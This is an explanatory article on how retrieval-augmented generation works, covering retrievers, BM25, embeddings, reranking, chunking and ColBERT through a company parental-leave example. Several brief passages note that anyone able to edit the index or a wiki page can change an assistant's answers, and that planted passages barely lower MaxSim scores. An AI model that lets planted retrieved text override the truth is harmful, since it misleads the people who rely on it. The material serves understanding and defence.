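# Retrieval-augmented generation: how it works and how retrieved text misleads or takes over the answer

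## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what happens at each stage?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a search component looks through a collection of documents, a program places the best passages next to the question, and a language model writes an answer from the combined text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, coined the term for a system that answered questions from Wikipedia. Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, list search engines, virtual assistants and customer-support chatbots among its current uses.

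A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the text before it.

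The context is everything the model receives before it answers, including the developer's instructions, the question and any passages. Every model has a maximum context length, so someone has to choose what to include. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without a search. It is stored in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and stops changing when training ends.

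That last fact is the main reason for RAG. A model cannot answer questions about a client's files or yesterday's news if neither was in its training data, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. Editing a collection of documents is much easier than training the model further on the new material (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning requires access to the parameters, which many commercial providers do not give, and it can damage abilities the model already had.

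Take a company whose employees can put questions to an assistant, and suppose one of them asks how long parental leave is. No general-purpose model will have learned this company's figure. The corpus, meaning the documents that the assistant can search, holds four relevant items:

- the current parental leave policy, which grants 20 weeks
- the 2022 policy that it replaced, which granted 12 weeks
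- a policy on holidays
- a staff wiki page for new parents, which any employee can edit

The right answer is 20 weeks. All four documents are genuine, and nobody has tampered with anything yet.

### From documents to an answer

The first stage, indexing, happens before anyone asks a question. A program splits each document into passages, often called chunks, which are the units the search will return. For each passage, it typically computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts lie close together, and it stores the results in an index for fast searching. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

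Cutting documents into pieces can lose information. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split about 21,000 paragraphs into non-overlapping pieces, discarded the very short leftovers, and checked whether the answers to 500 test questions had survived. Before any search took place, 23 answers were lost with 80-token pieces, but only 3 with 140-token pieces. The leave policy can suffer a similar but less visible loss. If the 2022 document has its "no longer in force" notice on page one and its figure of 12 weeks on page four, the passage with the figure carries no warning unless the indexing program copies a title or status onto every piece.

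The second stage begins when the employee asks their question. A retriever scores the passages against the query by comparing embeddings, matching words or both, and returns the k best (the top-k). Some systems rewrite the question first, because people often phrase a question differently from the document that answers it. Others add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the initial results. Suppose k is 3 and the assistant's retriever returns the current policy, the 2022 policy and the wiki page. The holiday policy also concerns time off, but it scores lower and is not returned.

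In the third stage a program assembles the context. For the parental leave question, the finished prompt might look like this:

```
Answer the employee's question using only the passages below.
If the passages do not contain the answer, state that you could not find it.

Passage 1. Parental leave policy (current)
Employees may take 20 weeks of paid parental leave.

Passage 2. Parental leave policy 2022
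Employees may take 12 weeks of paid parental leave.

Passage 3. Staff wiki: becoming a parent
Tell your manager early and agree on who will cover your projects.

Question: How long is parental leave?
```

Researchers use something similar in experiments. Muthyam's template has the passages first, then the question, then an instruction to answer briefly from the context alone or to say that the answer is missing. Real systems often add more, such as earlier conversation or a request for citations, but the prompt is still basically pieces of text joined end to end.

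The pieces have different authors, and much of what can go wrong with RAG depends on who they are.

| Part of the context | Who wrote it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The assistant's developer | The developer |
| Passages 1 and 2 | The personnel department | The personnel department |
| Passage 3 | Some employee, at some point | Any employee |
| Question | The employee who asks | The same employee |

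Text from outside authors enters the system at the indexing stage, when someone saves a document somewhere the indexing program covers. It enters the model's context at the third stage, when a search retrieves it. Months may pass between the two, and nobody has to look at the text in that time. For an assistant that searches the open web, the third row of the table would list anyone with a website.

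In the fourth stage, the model generates the answer one token at a time from this single sequence. The answer is likely to be "20 weeks", because Passage 1 states it and its title marks it as current. That answer is not guaranteed, because the instruction to use only the passages makes the model less likely to draw on other sources but does not switch off its parametric knowledge. In systems where the model decides when to search, the second, third and fourth stages can repeat several times before the employee sees anything.

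### The system of 2020

Lewis and colleagues combined two existing models. The retriever, Dense Passage Retriever, computes one embedding for the question and compares it with the stored embedding of each passage. The generator, BART, is a language model with 400 million parameters, which is small by present standards. A probability formula joins the two models so that training can adjust them together, unlike a search engine simply attached to a text generator.

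In the version that the paper calls RAG-Sequence, write x for the question, y for a complete answer and z for a passage. Then

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_{\eta}(z \mid x)\; p_{\theta}(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor, with parameters η, is the probability that the retriever assigns to passage z for this question. The second, with parameters θ, is the probability that the generator produces answer y given the question and that passage. The system runs the generator separately on each of the top-k passages, then adds up the answer probabilities, each weighted by its passage's probability. The sum is an approximation because the exact version would include every passage in the corpus.

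Suppose that the retriever returns two passages for the parental leave question, the current policy with probability 0.7 and the 2022 policy with probability 0.3. Given the current policy, the generator produces "20 weeks" with probability 0.9. Given only the 2022 policy, it does so with probability 0.2. The total probability of "20 weeks" is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.

If the retriever had ranked the two policies the other way round, with 0.3 for the current one and 0.7 for the old one, the total would have been 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, with no change to the generator. A second version, RAG-Token, computes the weighted sum separately for each token, so one answer can draw its first half from one passage and its second half from another.

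Lewis and colleagues trained the system on pairs of questions and correct answers, with no labels for which passage it should find. They adjusted the parameters to make the correct answers more probable. Because the retriever's probabilities are part of the formula, this also changed how the system encoded questions for the search. They kept the passage embeddings fixed because changing them would have meant periodically recomputing the index of 21 million entries.

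On Natural Questions, a test set of real search queries, RAG-Sequence gave the exact expected answer 44.5% of the time. The best model without retrieval in the comparison, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, did so 36.6% of the time, even though it was far larger than RAG-Sequence's generator.

A single answer can mix knowledge from retrieved text with knowledge stored in the model's parameters. In one of the paper's examples, the RAG-Token system had to write a quiz clue about Hemingway and produced one that named two of his novels. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the first word of the title but had much less effect on the rest. When the researchers gave plain BART the words "The Sun" without any passage, it completed the title. The retrieved passage had prompted the title, and the parameters had supplied the rest of it. A reader who sees only the finished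 sentence cannot tell which words came from the passage and which came from the parameters.

The paper's most informative experiment for safety is a short one on swapping the index. Lewis and colleagues built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy. They listed 82 world leadership positions whose holder had changed between the two dates, and asked the same trained system who held each one.

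| Index | Correct for the leaders of 2016 | Correct for the leaders of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Between the rows, the researchers replaced the documents without retraining anything, and the answers changed accordingly. They presented this as an advantage, and it is, because a company that raises its parental leave to 24 weeks can update its assistant by editing a file. They also described the index as "human-writable" memory. But a false document would change the answers just as well as a new one, because no part of the system checks whether the text in the index is true. Anyone who can edit the index can therefore change the answers. In the example company, that means the personnel department for the two policies and every employee for the wiki page. Lewis and colleagues warned that no external source of knowledge will probably ever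 be entirely factual, although they were thinking of Wikipedia's ordinary errors and biases.

### What current systems do differently

Most systems today have dropped the formula and the joint training. They put all the passages into one prompt and send it to a general-purpose model that someone else trained without a particular retriever in mind. Ram, Levine and colleagues argued for this approach early on in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023). They placed a retrieved document in front of the input of unmodified models and measured how well the models predicted text from five collections, including Wikipedia, news and legal documents. This improved prediction about as much as using a model with two to three times as many parameters. Tang and colleagues now describe pasting passages into the prompt as the default, alongside rarer designs that feed them into the model's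 internal layers, blend them into its output probabilities or write them into its parameters.

The switch can reduce accuracy. When Lewis and colleagues froze their retriever and trained only the generator, RAG-Sequence's score on the development questions of Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 41.2%. That is a modest loss if it allows the use of a much stronger model, and a company that rents its model over the internet has little choice. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, notes that some designs still train the retriever and generator together, while others keep the retriever fixed and rely on the generator to handle whatever it returns.

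In the 2020 formula, a passage with a retrieval probability of 0.3 can add at most 0.3 to the probability of any answer, however persuasive its wording. Pasting passages into the prompt removes that limit, because the retriever's scores only determine which passages are included and usually their order. The model receives the text without the scores, so a passage that barely made the top-k could in principle determine the whole answer.

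Pasting the passages into one prompt has the benefit of letting the model compare them. In RAG-Sequence, the generator received the 2022 policy on its own and had little reason not to answer "12 weeks". With both policies in the prompt, a capable model can use the titles to work out which is in force. How reliably it does so has to be tested, and it cannot do so if the indexing program has lost the titles.

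### How errors at different stages combine

A correct answer normally needs two things to go right: the search has to find the evidence, and the model has to use it. Suppose that the retriever finds the necessary passage for 90% of questions. Suppose also that the model answers correctly 85% of the time when it has the evidence and 10% of the time when it does not. Overall accuracy is then

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.765 + 0.010 = 0.775,

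or 77.5%. Both components look respectable on their own, and the assistant is still wrong more than one time in five. Of the 22.5 percentage points of wrong answers, 13.5 come from questions where the evidence was right there in the prompt and 9 from questions where it was missing. A perfect retriever would raise the total to 85% and no further.

These numbers are invented, but the general picture agrees with what researchers find. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) analyzes 200 wrong answers from a system that searches repeatedly. Failed retrieval accounted for 32.5% of them, and in another 31.0% the generator had the correct evidence but still produced a flawed answer. Most of the rest came from a component that judges whether the system has gathered enough evidence.

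The figure of 10% without evidence is realistic for public facts. In experiments by Lewis and colleagues, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. For a private fact, such as the length of parental leave at one company, the figure should be close to zero, apart from lucky guesses. Published scores also call for caution because, as Tang and colleagues observe, the usual test sets rely on public documents older than the models under test, so part of every score reflects what the model already knew.

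The 90% for retrieval is probably too high for a company's own files. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) compared Wikipedia with collections of financial filings, patents and US law, where the same facts and phrases recur in many documents. For questions that combine four separate facts, a strong retriever placed all the necessary information in its first ten results 66.4% of the time on Wikipedia, 27.9% on patents, 8.5% on financial filings and 5.0% on law. A question about parental leave needs only one fact and is much easier, but a corpus with two nearly identical leave policies is more like the legal code than like Wikipedia.

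The calculation also treats the two rates as independent, but in practice raising one can lower the other. Muthyam increased the number of retrieved passages from two to five and averaged the results over several settings. The share of questions for which the search found the right source paragraph rose from 72.6% to 83.4%. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 45.5% to 48.1% at three passages, then fell to 36.7% at five.

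Muthyam suggests that the extra text either diluted the relevant part or exceeded the model's 512-token limit. The second explanation is plausible because the template put the question and then the instruction after the passages, so cutting off the end of the input would remove the instruction first and then the question. This single-author study tested one small model, so it is not a reliable guide to the size of the drop in current models, which accept far longer contexts. With any model, though, a score for final answers alone cannot show whether the search missed the evidence or the model had it and did not use it, and these two faults need different fixes.

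## How does a retriever decide which passages to return?

A retriever scores a passage by how closely its words or meaning match the question. Many systems combine methods, running fast ones on the whole index and a slower one on the few passages that remain. The retriever can only return pieces that the indexing program has made, so the results partly depend on choices someone made when building the index.

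### Cutting documents into passages

Suppose that the current parental leave policy has an exception right after its main rule:

> Employees may take 20 weeks of paid parental leave. Those with less than a year of service may take 10 weeks.

If the indexing program cuts between the two sentences, the second passage contains neither "parental" nor "leave", and a search for parental leave may well miss it. If it does, an employee who joined last month gets the answer "20 weeks", which matches the retrieved passage but is wrong for them. A cut can also separate a rule from its date, much as the 2022 policy could lose its "no longer in force" notice.

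As a common precaution, each passage repeats the last few sentences of the one before. Bennani (2026) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* that this overlap brought no measurable benefit on Natural Questions and made indexing more expensive, and that cutting at the ends of sentences was the most cost-effective method tested. But questions in that test set often have short factual answers that fit in one sentence, so there were few split answers for overlap to repair. I don't expect the result to hold for policies full of exceptions.

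Another precaution is to cut a document at its own divisions, such as headings and numbered clauses. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared 36 ways of cutting across six subject areas and five embedding models. Methods that followed a document's structure or adapted to its content often did better than methods that cut it into pieces of fixed size.

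### Rewriting the question

An employee may well type "baby due in march, how much time do i get", which shares almost no words with the policy. Many systems therefore have a language model rewrite the question before the search, perhaps as "How long is parental leave?" A variant called Query2Doc, which Tang and colleagues describe, has the model invent a passage that could answer the question and then searches with both. The invented passage helps the search because its wording resembles that of a real policy. It might give the wrong number of weeks, but this does little harm if the system uses it only for searching.

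Tang and colleagues report that rewriting a query helps most when questions and evidence are least alike. Rewriting can also make a search worse. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) measured the effect with nDCG@10, a score that gives more credit for relevant passages ranked higher in the first ten results. Rewriting lowered the score by 9.0% on a set of financial questions that were already well formed, and raised it by 5.1% on a set of only 50 questions about COVID-19. It made no clear difference on scientific claims.

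In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025), rewriting the question tended to help weak retrievers, but every rewriting method tested hurt the strongest one. The researchers suggest that a rewrite can dilute the original question with superfluous or incorrect details. A sensible compromise is to search with both versions and merge the results. *Better Together* (2026) tested rewriting with a strong modern search system and found that it helped when the rewrite supplemented the original question rather than replacing it.

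### Matching words with BM25

BM25 is a formula for scoring passages by the words they share with the question. It grew out of research in the 1970s and 1980s, and search engines still use it. For a question Q and a passage D, the score is

$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words t of the question. The logarithm gives rarer words more weight, where N is the number of passages in the index and n_t is the number that contain t. If the company has 1,000 passages, of which 10 contain "parental" and 200 contain "leave", the weights are 4.56 and 1.61, so a match on "parental" counts almost three times as much.

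The fraction accounts for repetition and length. f_t is how often the word occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length in words and L is the average length. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly the gain from each repetition shrinks. With k₁ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 1.00, two give 1.38 and ten give only 1.96. The constant b, usually 0.75, controls the penalty for length, which is needed because long passages contain more words of every kind. In a passage twice the average length, one occurrence gives 0.71.

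If the passages in the parental leave prompt are of average length, the current policy scores 1.375 × (4.56 + 1.61) = 8.48, because it contains "parental" twice and "leave" twice. The 2022 policy also contains each word twice and is the same length, so it gets the same score. "Current", "2022" and the number of weeks don't affect the scores because they aren't in the question.

The wiki page scores zero because it contains "parent" but not "parental", and BM25 treats these as unrelated words unless the software strips word endings first. The holiday policy also scores zero if it never uses the word "leave".

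### Comparing embeddings

Single-vector retrieval can find the wiki page by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. When the index is built, a model called an encoder converts each passage into an embedding. When a question arrives, a second encoder converts the question into an embedding of the same length. The retriever scores each passage by taking the dot product of the two embeddings, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

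Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an illustration. If the question is (3, 1) and the current policy is (4, 1), the policy's score is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13. The 2022 policy, at (4, 1.2), scores 13.2, the wiki page, at (2, 2), scores 8, and the holiday policy, at (1, 3), scores 6. The wiki page now comes third, but the 2022 policy ranks above the current one because its second number is only 0.2 higher. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days", where the question is almost equally similar to both versions.

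The encoders learn from pairs of questions and relevant passages. Training adjusts them to raise the dot product of the embeddings in each pair and lower it for mismatched pairs, so a question can end up close to a passage that uses different words. Everything in a passage has to fit into one embedding, whereas late-interaction retrievers such as ColBERT keep one for every token.

Computing a dot product with every passage takes too long in a large index, so most systems use approximate nearest-neighbor search. Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system used a common type that links each embedding to some of its neighbors in a graph. The search starts at one embedding, moves to a neighbor that is closer to the question, and repeats this until no neighbor is closer. It examines only a small part of the index, but it occasionally misses a passage that an exhaustive search would find.

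### Reranking the candidates

Separate encoders allow the index to be prepared in advance, but they process each passage independently of the question. A cross-encoder takes the question and one passage as a single text and outputs a relevance score. It can relate "how long" in the question directly to "20 weeks" in the passage. Because the score depends on both texts, the system can't compute it before the question arrives.

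| Method | Prepared in advance | Work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word counts, and a list of passages for each word | Adding up scores for passages that share a word with the question |
| Single-vector retrieval | One embedding per passage | One encoder run, then dot products with part of the index |
| Cross-encoder | Nothing | One model run for every passage it scores |

If a cross-encoder needed 5 milliseconds per passage, scoring all 21 million passages in the 2020 Wikipedia index would take about 29 hours for a single question. Scoring 100 candidates would take half a second. Better hardware would shorten both times, but the ratio would stay the same.

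This is why cross-encoders serve as rerankers. A fast search collects perhaps 100 candidates, and the cross-encoder sorts them. The reranker cannot recover a passage that the fast search missed, a limitation that *TimelyRAG* (2026) acknowledges in its own method.

### Combining two rankings

Word matching finds exact names and codes, while embeddings find paraphrases, so many systems run both and merge the results. This is called hybrid search. Adding the two scores directly would make little sense, because a BM25 score of 8.48 and a dot product of 13 are on unrelated scales. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the positions in each list:

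$$\text{score}(D)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_i(D)}$$

Real policies run to several pages, so their passages rarely tie as they did above. Suppose the 2022 policy ranks 1st in the embedding list and 4th in the BM25 list, while the current policy ranks 2nd in both. The 2022 policy scores 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320. The current policy scores slightly higher, at 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323, but only because of where it happened to rank in the two lists.

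The number 60 is a convention, and it makes agreement between the lists more important than first place in one of them. With any constant below 2, the 2022 policy would have won. With 60, a passage ranked 61st in both lists beats one ranked 1st in one list and missing from the other. That is a drawback when one method is right and the other has missed the passage, as BM25 did with the wiki page.

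### Measuring whether the search worked

Recall@k is the share of a question's relevant passages that appear in the top k, averaged over all test questions. If each question has only one relevant passage, recall@k is the share of questions for which that passage appears in the top k. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also accounts for position. Each question scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or 0 if the search did not find one, and MRR is the average of these scores.

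If the relevant passage ranks 1st, 2nd and 4th for three questions and is missing for a fourth, recall@3 is 2/4, or 50%, and recall@5 is 3/4, or 75%. MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.44. For RAG, recall at the number of passages that go into the prompt is usually more useful than MRR, because a passage left out of the prompt cannot help the model.

Both measures depend on who decides what is relevant. In *The Effect of Text Chunk Size on Retrieval-Augmented Generation Performance* (2026), a language model checked whether each retrieved passage contained the information needed to answer. Such a check could easily count the 2022 leave policy as relevant, since it does contain an answer.

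No retrieval method does best on every test. Lewis and colleagues replaced their learned retriever with BM25 and measured the accuracy of the final answers. On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, where the system decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it, BM25 scored slightly higher, at 75.1% against 74.5%. The researchers suggest that FEVER claims center on named people, places and things, which suits BM25's word matching. The learned retriever also had an advantage on Natural Questions because its initial training included questions from that set.

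### What the scores leave out

A passage can closely resemble a question and still be false. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested whether retrievers and rerankers built from language models could still distinguish true statements from false ones. Each test item had an opening text and four continuations, one true and three containing a small factual error. The original language models gave the highest probability to the true continuation 60–70% of the time. The retrievers built from them typically gave it the highest score 25–35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

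The researchers then gave the best retriever 1,000 candidates instead of four, adding continuations from other items. Its accuracy fell only from 33.3% to 26.6%. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so the retriever was still very good at finding the right topic, but it had little ability to pick the true statement among several on that topic. The test is harsh because retrievers aren't trained to check facts, but many people who use RAG assume that a high score means a reliable passage.

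Retrievers can also fail at their actual job of finding the passage with the answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, studied what raises a score apart from the answer. They used a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts and the sentences that support them. From these they built pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each test:

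- **Length.** A single sentence with the answer scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article.
- **Position.** A document scored higher when the sentence with the answer came at the beginning.
- **Literal wording.** A document scored higher when it used the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" in both rather than "US" in one and "United States" in the other.
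- **Repetition.** Additional mentions of the name in the question raised the score, although this effect was weaker than the others.

The researchers then combined these features in pairs of documents. One document in each pair repeated the name from the question, was very short and did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The eight retrievers they tested scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs, even though GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it received that document.

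These results do not show how often retrievers fail in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the pairs to be as difficult as possible and few real documents contain one useful sentence among eight irrelevant ones. But a milder version could occur on a company intranet. A notice that reads "Parental leave: our parental leave policy has changed" contains no figure for the leave, but it could well outrank the page that does because it is short and repeats the right words.

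In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that current embedding models still favor early text, and that the preference grows with document length. They tested ten models on questions whose answers appeared at different positions in documents in ten languages. For documents of up to 512 tokens, the search score at the worst position was on average 18% below the score at the best position. For documents of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, the gap was 41%. Between these lengths, the gap grew only from 14% to 22% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b, but from 19% to 81% for NV-Embed-v2, which, unusually, did better with answers near the end.

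Much of this bias appears to come from training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on questions whose answers came at the beginning, middle or end of a document, or in an equal mix of the three. The retrievers worked best when the answer was in the position their training had emphasized. Training on the equal mix reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87% without making the search worse overall.

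A company that rents its embedding model cannot retrain it, but it can use shorter passages. These weaken the bias, though they are more likely to separate a rule from its exception. The company can also add BM25, which counts words regardless of their position.

Rerankers can rank an outdated passage above the current one that contains the answer. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football team. Each question came with one correct passage from a current Wikipedia page and 50 wrong ones, some outdated and others current but without the answer. Every passage carried its date. When a wrong passage outranked the correct one, it was outdated in 84–98% of cases. These percentages partly depend on how many of the 50 were outdated, so they don't measure how often rerankers make this mistake.

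Qwen3-Reranker-8B was the strongest reranker on questions that explicitly asked for the latest information, with an MRR of 0.66. Its MRR fell to 0.58 when the questions only implied this through the present tense, as in "How long is parental leave?", although several other rerankers did better on the implicit version. The right passage was among its first ten results at least 95% of the time with either wording. The prompt therefore usually contains the current passage along with outdated ones, and the language model has to work out which is current.

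Adding a bonus for recent passages can improve ranking on questions about changing facts but worsen it on other questions. In the same study, one such method raised a ranking score from 62 to 78 on changing facts, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on questions where the dates were random and therefore irrelevant. An and colleagues did better by searching automatically for a good instruction to give the reranker. With their best instruction for changing facts, the reranker scored 79 on those questions and 59 on the others.

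For a small corpus, a simpler solution is to remove the 2022 policy from the index, but then the retriever can't return it when someone asks how much leave they were entitled to in 2023.

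## How do ColBERT and other late-interaction retrievers work?

ColBERT is a retriever that keeps one embedding for every token of a passage instead of one for the whole passage. Khattab and Zaharia (2020) introduced it as a compromise between single-vector retrieval, which is fast, and cross-encoders, which are more accurate but slow. ColBERT encodes the question and the passage separately and compares their token embeddings only at the end, which is why Khattab and Zaharia called the method late interaction.

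### One vector for each token

The encoder is BERT, a language model that takes in a text and outputs an embedding for each token. Each embedding depends on the whole text, so "leave" in "parental leave" gets a different one from "leave" in "leave your badge at reception". When the index is built, each passage goes through four steps:

1. A program splits the passage into tokens and adds a marker that identifies it as a document.
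2. BERT computes an embedding for each token.
3. One more layer of the model shortens each embedding to 128 numbers.
4. The program scales every vector to length 1 and discards the vectors for punctuation marks.

ColBERT encodes the question with the same model but a different marker. It always uses 32 vectors for a question, so it shortens longer questions and pads shorter ones with BERT's mask tokens, which are blanks that BERT learned to fill in from the surrounding text. The blanks also get embeddings, which depend on the question.

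Khattab and Zaharia hoped that the blanks would add related terms to the question or give more weight to its important words. Rankings became noticeably worse without them. *LIR*, a workshop overview of the field (Clavié, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports that later research found the blanks give more weight to important words, rather like BM25's weights for rare words, but don't add related terms.

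### Scoring with MaxSim

The score of a passage d for a question q is

$$S(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{32}\;\max_{j}\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

where the q's are the question's vectors and the d's are the passage's. For each question vector, the retriever computes the dot product with every passage vector and keeps the largest. It then adds up these maxima. This operation is called MaxSim, and it has no parameters of its own to train.

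A toy example with two numbers per vector shows how late interaction differs from averaging. The question has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which could stand for "parental" and "leave".

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) three times |
| Best match for (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Best match for (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **MaxSim** | **2.0** | **1.4** |
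| Average vector | (0.13, 0.07) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| **Dot product with the question's average, (0.5, 0.5)** | **0.1** | **0.7** |

Passage A matches both words exactly and also contains something unrelated. Passage B is loosely related to both words throughout. MaxSim ranks A higher, but averaging ranks B higher because A's unrelated vector cancels most of the two good matches.

The toy case makes single-vector retrieval look worse than it is, because a trained encoder does more than average token vectors. Training adjusts the whole model so that its one embedding keeps the information people are likely to ask about. Khattab and Zaharia therefore trained a single-vector version of ColBERT whose embedding has 4,096 numbers, as many as ColBERT uses for a question. It still ranked passages considerably worse than ColBERT, as did a version that kept the token vectors but used the average similarity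 instead of the maximum.

Because only the best matches count, irrelevant text does little to lower a passage's score. That should help when a passage has only one useful sentence. However, longer passages also have more chances of a good match, and anyone who plants a passage can include other text with little effect on its score. MaxSim does not penalize outdated documents such as the 2022 leave policy.

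### Training on triples

ColBERT learns from triples of a question, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. It scores both passages, and the training program converts the two scores into a probability that the relevant one is the better match:

$$p=\frac{e^{S(q,d^+)}}{e^{S(q,d^+)}+e^{S(q,d^-)}}$$

If A is the relevant passage in the toy case, the scores of 2.0 and 1.4 give it a probability of 0.65. Training changes the encoder to push this probability toward 1.

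The irrelevant passages came from BM25 results that no annotator had marked as relevant. Some may have been relevant anyway, because annotators had looked at very few passages per question, and training penalizes a good passage that they missed. *ColBERTv2* (Santhanam, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) used a cross-encoder to provide better examples. The cross-encoder scored passages that ColBERT itself had ranked highly, and ColBERT then learned to reproduce the relative scores of 64 passages at a time. Learning from another model's scores, which is called distillation, lets the retriever learn that one passage is slightly worse than another, whereas a triple only labels one as relevant and the other as irrelevant.

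### Searching the whole corpus

Computing MaxSim for millions of passages would take too long, so ColBERT searches in two stages. First, it searches the token vectors of all passages for the approximate nearest neighbors of each of the 32 question vectors. Khattab and Zaharia collected the 1,000 closest token vectors for each question vector and looked up which passages they came from. Many of these vectors come from the same passages, so the list of passages is much shorter than the possible 32,000. Second, ColBERT loads all the vectors of the listed passages and computes their exact MaxSim scores.

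ColBERT can also skip the first stage and rerank a list of results from BM25. Khattab and Zaharia tested both approaches on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real questions from the Bing search engine. For comparison, they trained a BERT cross-encoder with the same objective. MRR@10 is MRR calculated from only the first ten results, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System in 2020 | MRR@10 | Time per question |
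|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, reranking BM25's 1,000 passages | 36.0 | 10,700 ms |
| ColBERT, reranking the same passages | 34.9 | 61 ms |
| ColBERT, searching the full corpus | 36.0 | 458 ms |

The reranking times leave out the BM25 search, and the full search ran on different hardware. Even so, ColBERT came within 1.1 points of the cross-encoder in less than a hundredth of the time. Encoding the question and computing MaxSim took only 13 of its 61 milliseconds, and moving stored vectors to the graphics processor took most of the rest.

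The full search made a bigger difference to which passages ColBERT found. Its recall@1000 was 96.8%, against 81.4% when it reranked BM25's list. ColBERT's first 50 results contained the relevant passage more often (82.9%) than BM25's first 1,000. A better-tuned BM25 reached 85.7% with 1,000 results. Newer models of every kind have since overtaken both systems.

### Storing and searching fewer numbers

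One vector per token takes a lot of space. Suppose that a company has 100,000 passages of 150 tokens each and stores every number in 2 bytes. ColBERT needs

100,000 × 150 × 128 × 2 bytes = 3.84 GB,

while a single vector of 768 numbers per passage needs only 0.15 GB. An ordinary laptop can hold either index. For the 21 million passages of the 2020 Wikipedia index, the same calculation gives about 806 GB against 32 GB, and the difference becomes expensive.

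Santhanam and colleagues noticed that the vectors for one sense of a word lie close together wherever the word occurs, so ColBERTv2 compresses the vectors by grouping them into clusters. It stores each vector as the number of its cluster plus a rough description of how it differs from the cluster's center. With 1 bit for each of the vector's 128 numbers, the description can record only whether that number is above or below the center's, while 2 bits make it somewhat finer.

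| Stored form | Size | 100,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| ColBERT | 256 bytes per token | 3.84 GB |
| ColBERTv2, 2 bits per number | 36 bytes per token | 0.54 GB |
| ColBERTv2, 1 bit per number | 20 bytes per token | 0.30 GB |
| Single vector of 768 numbers | 1,536 bytes per passage | 0.15 GB |

The table counts only the vectors. Santhanam and colleagues report that complete indexes become 6 to 10 times smaller with little loss of quality.

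Restoring the compressed vectors takes time, so the search engine *PLAID* (2022) avoids it for most passages. It first compares the question's vectors with the cluster centers, then approximates each candidate's MaxSim score by treating every token as if it lay at the center of its cluster. These steps resemble BM25, with clusters in place of words. PLAID then drops the candidates that score poorly, restores the vectors of the rest, and uses those vectors to compute their MaxSim scores.

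WARP is a search engine for XTR, a variant of ColBERT that can score a passage using only the token vectors that the first search returned. If none of them matches a particular question vector, WARP estimates the missing score, so it never has to load the rest of the passage's vectors.

MUVERA turns each set of vectors into one long vector, so that ordinary single-vector software can find the candidates. It divides the vector space into random regions and gives each region its own block in the long vector. For a passage, each block contains the average of the passage's vectors in that region. If the passage has no vectors there, the block contains whichever of its vectors is nearest to the region. For a question, each block contains the sum of the question's vectors in that region.

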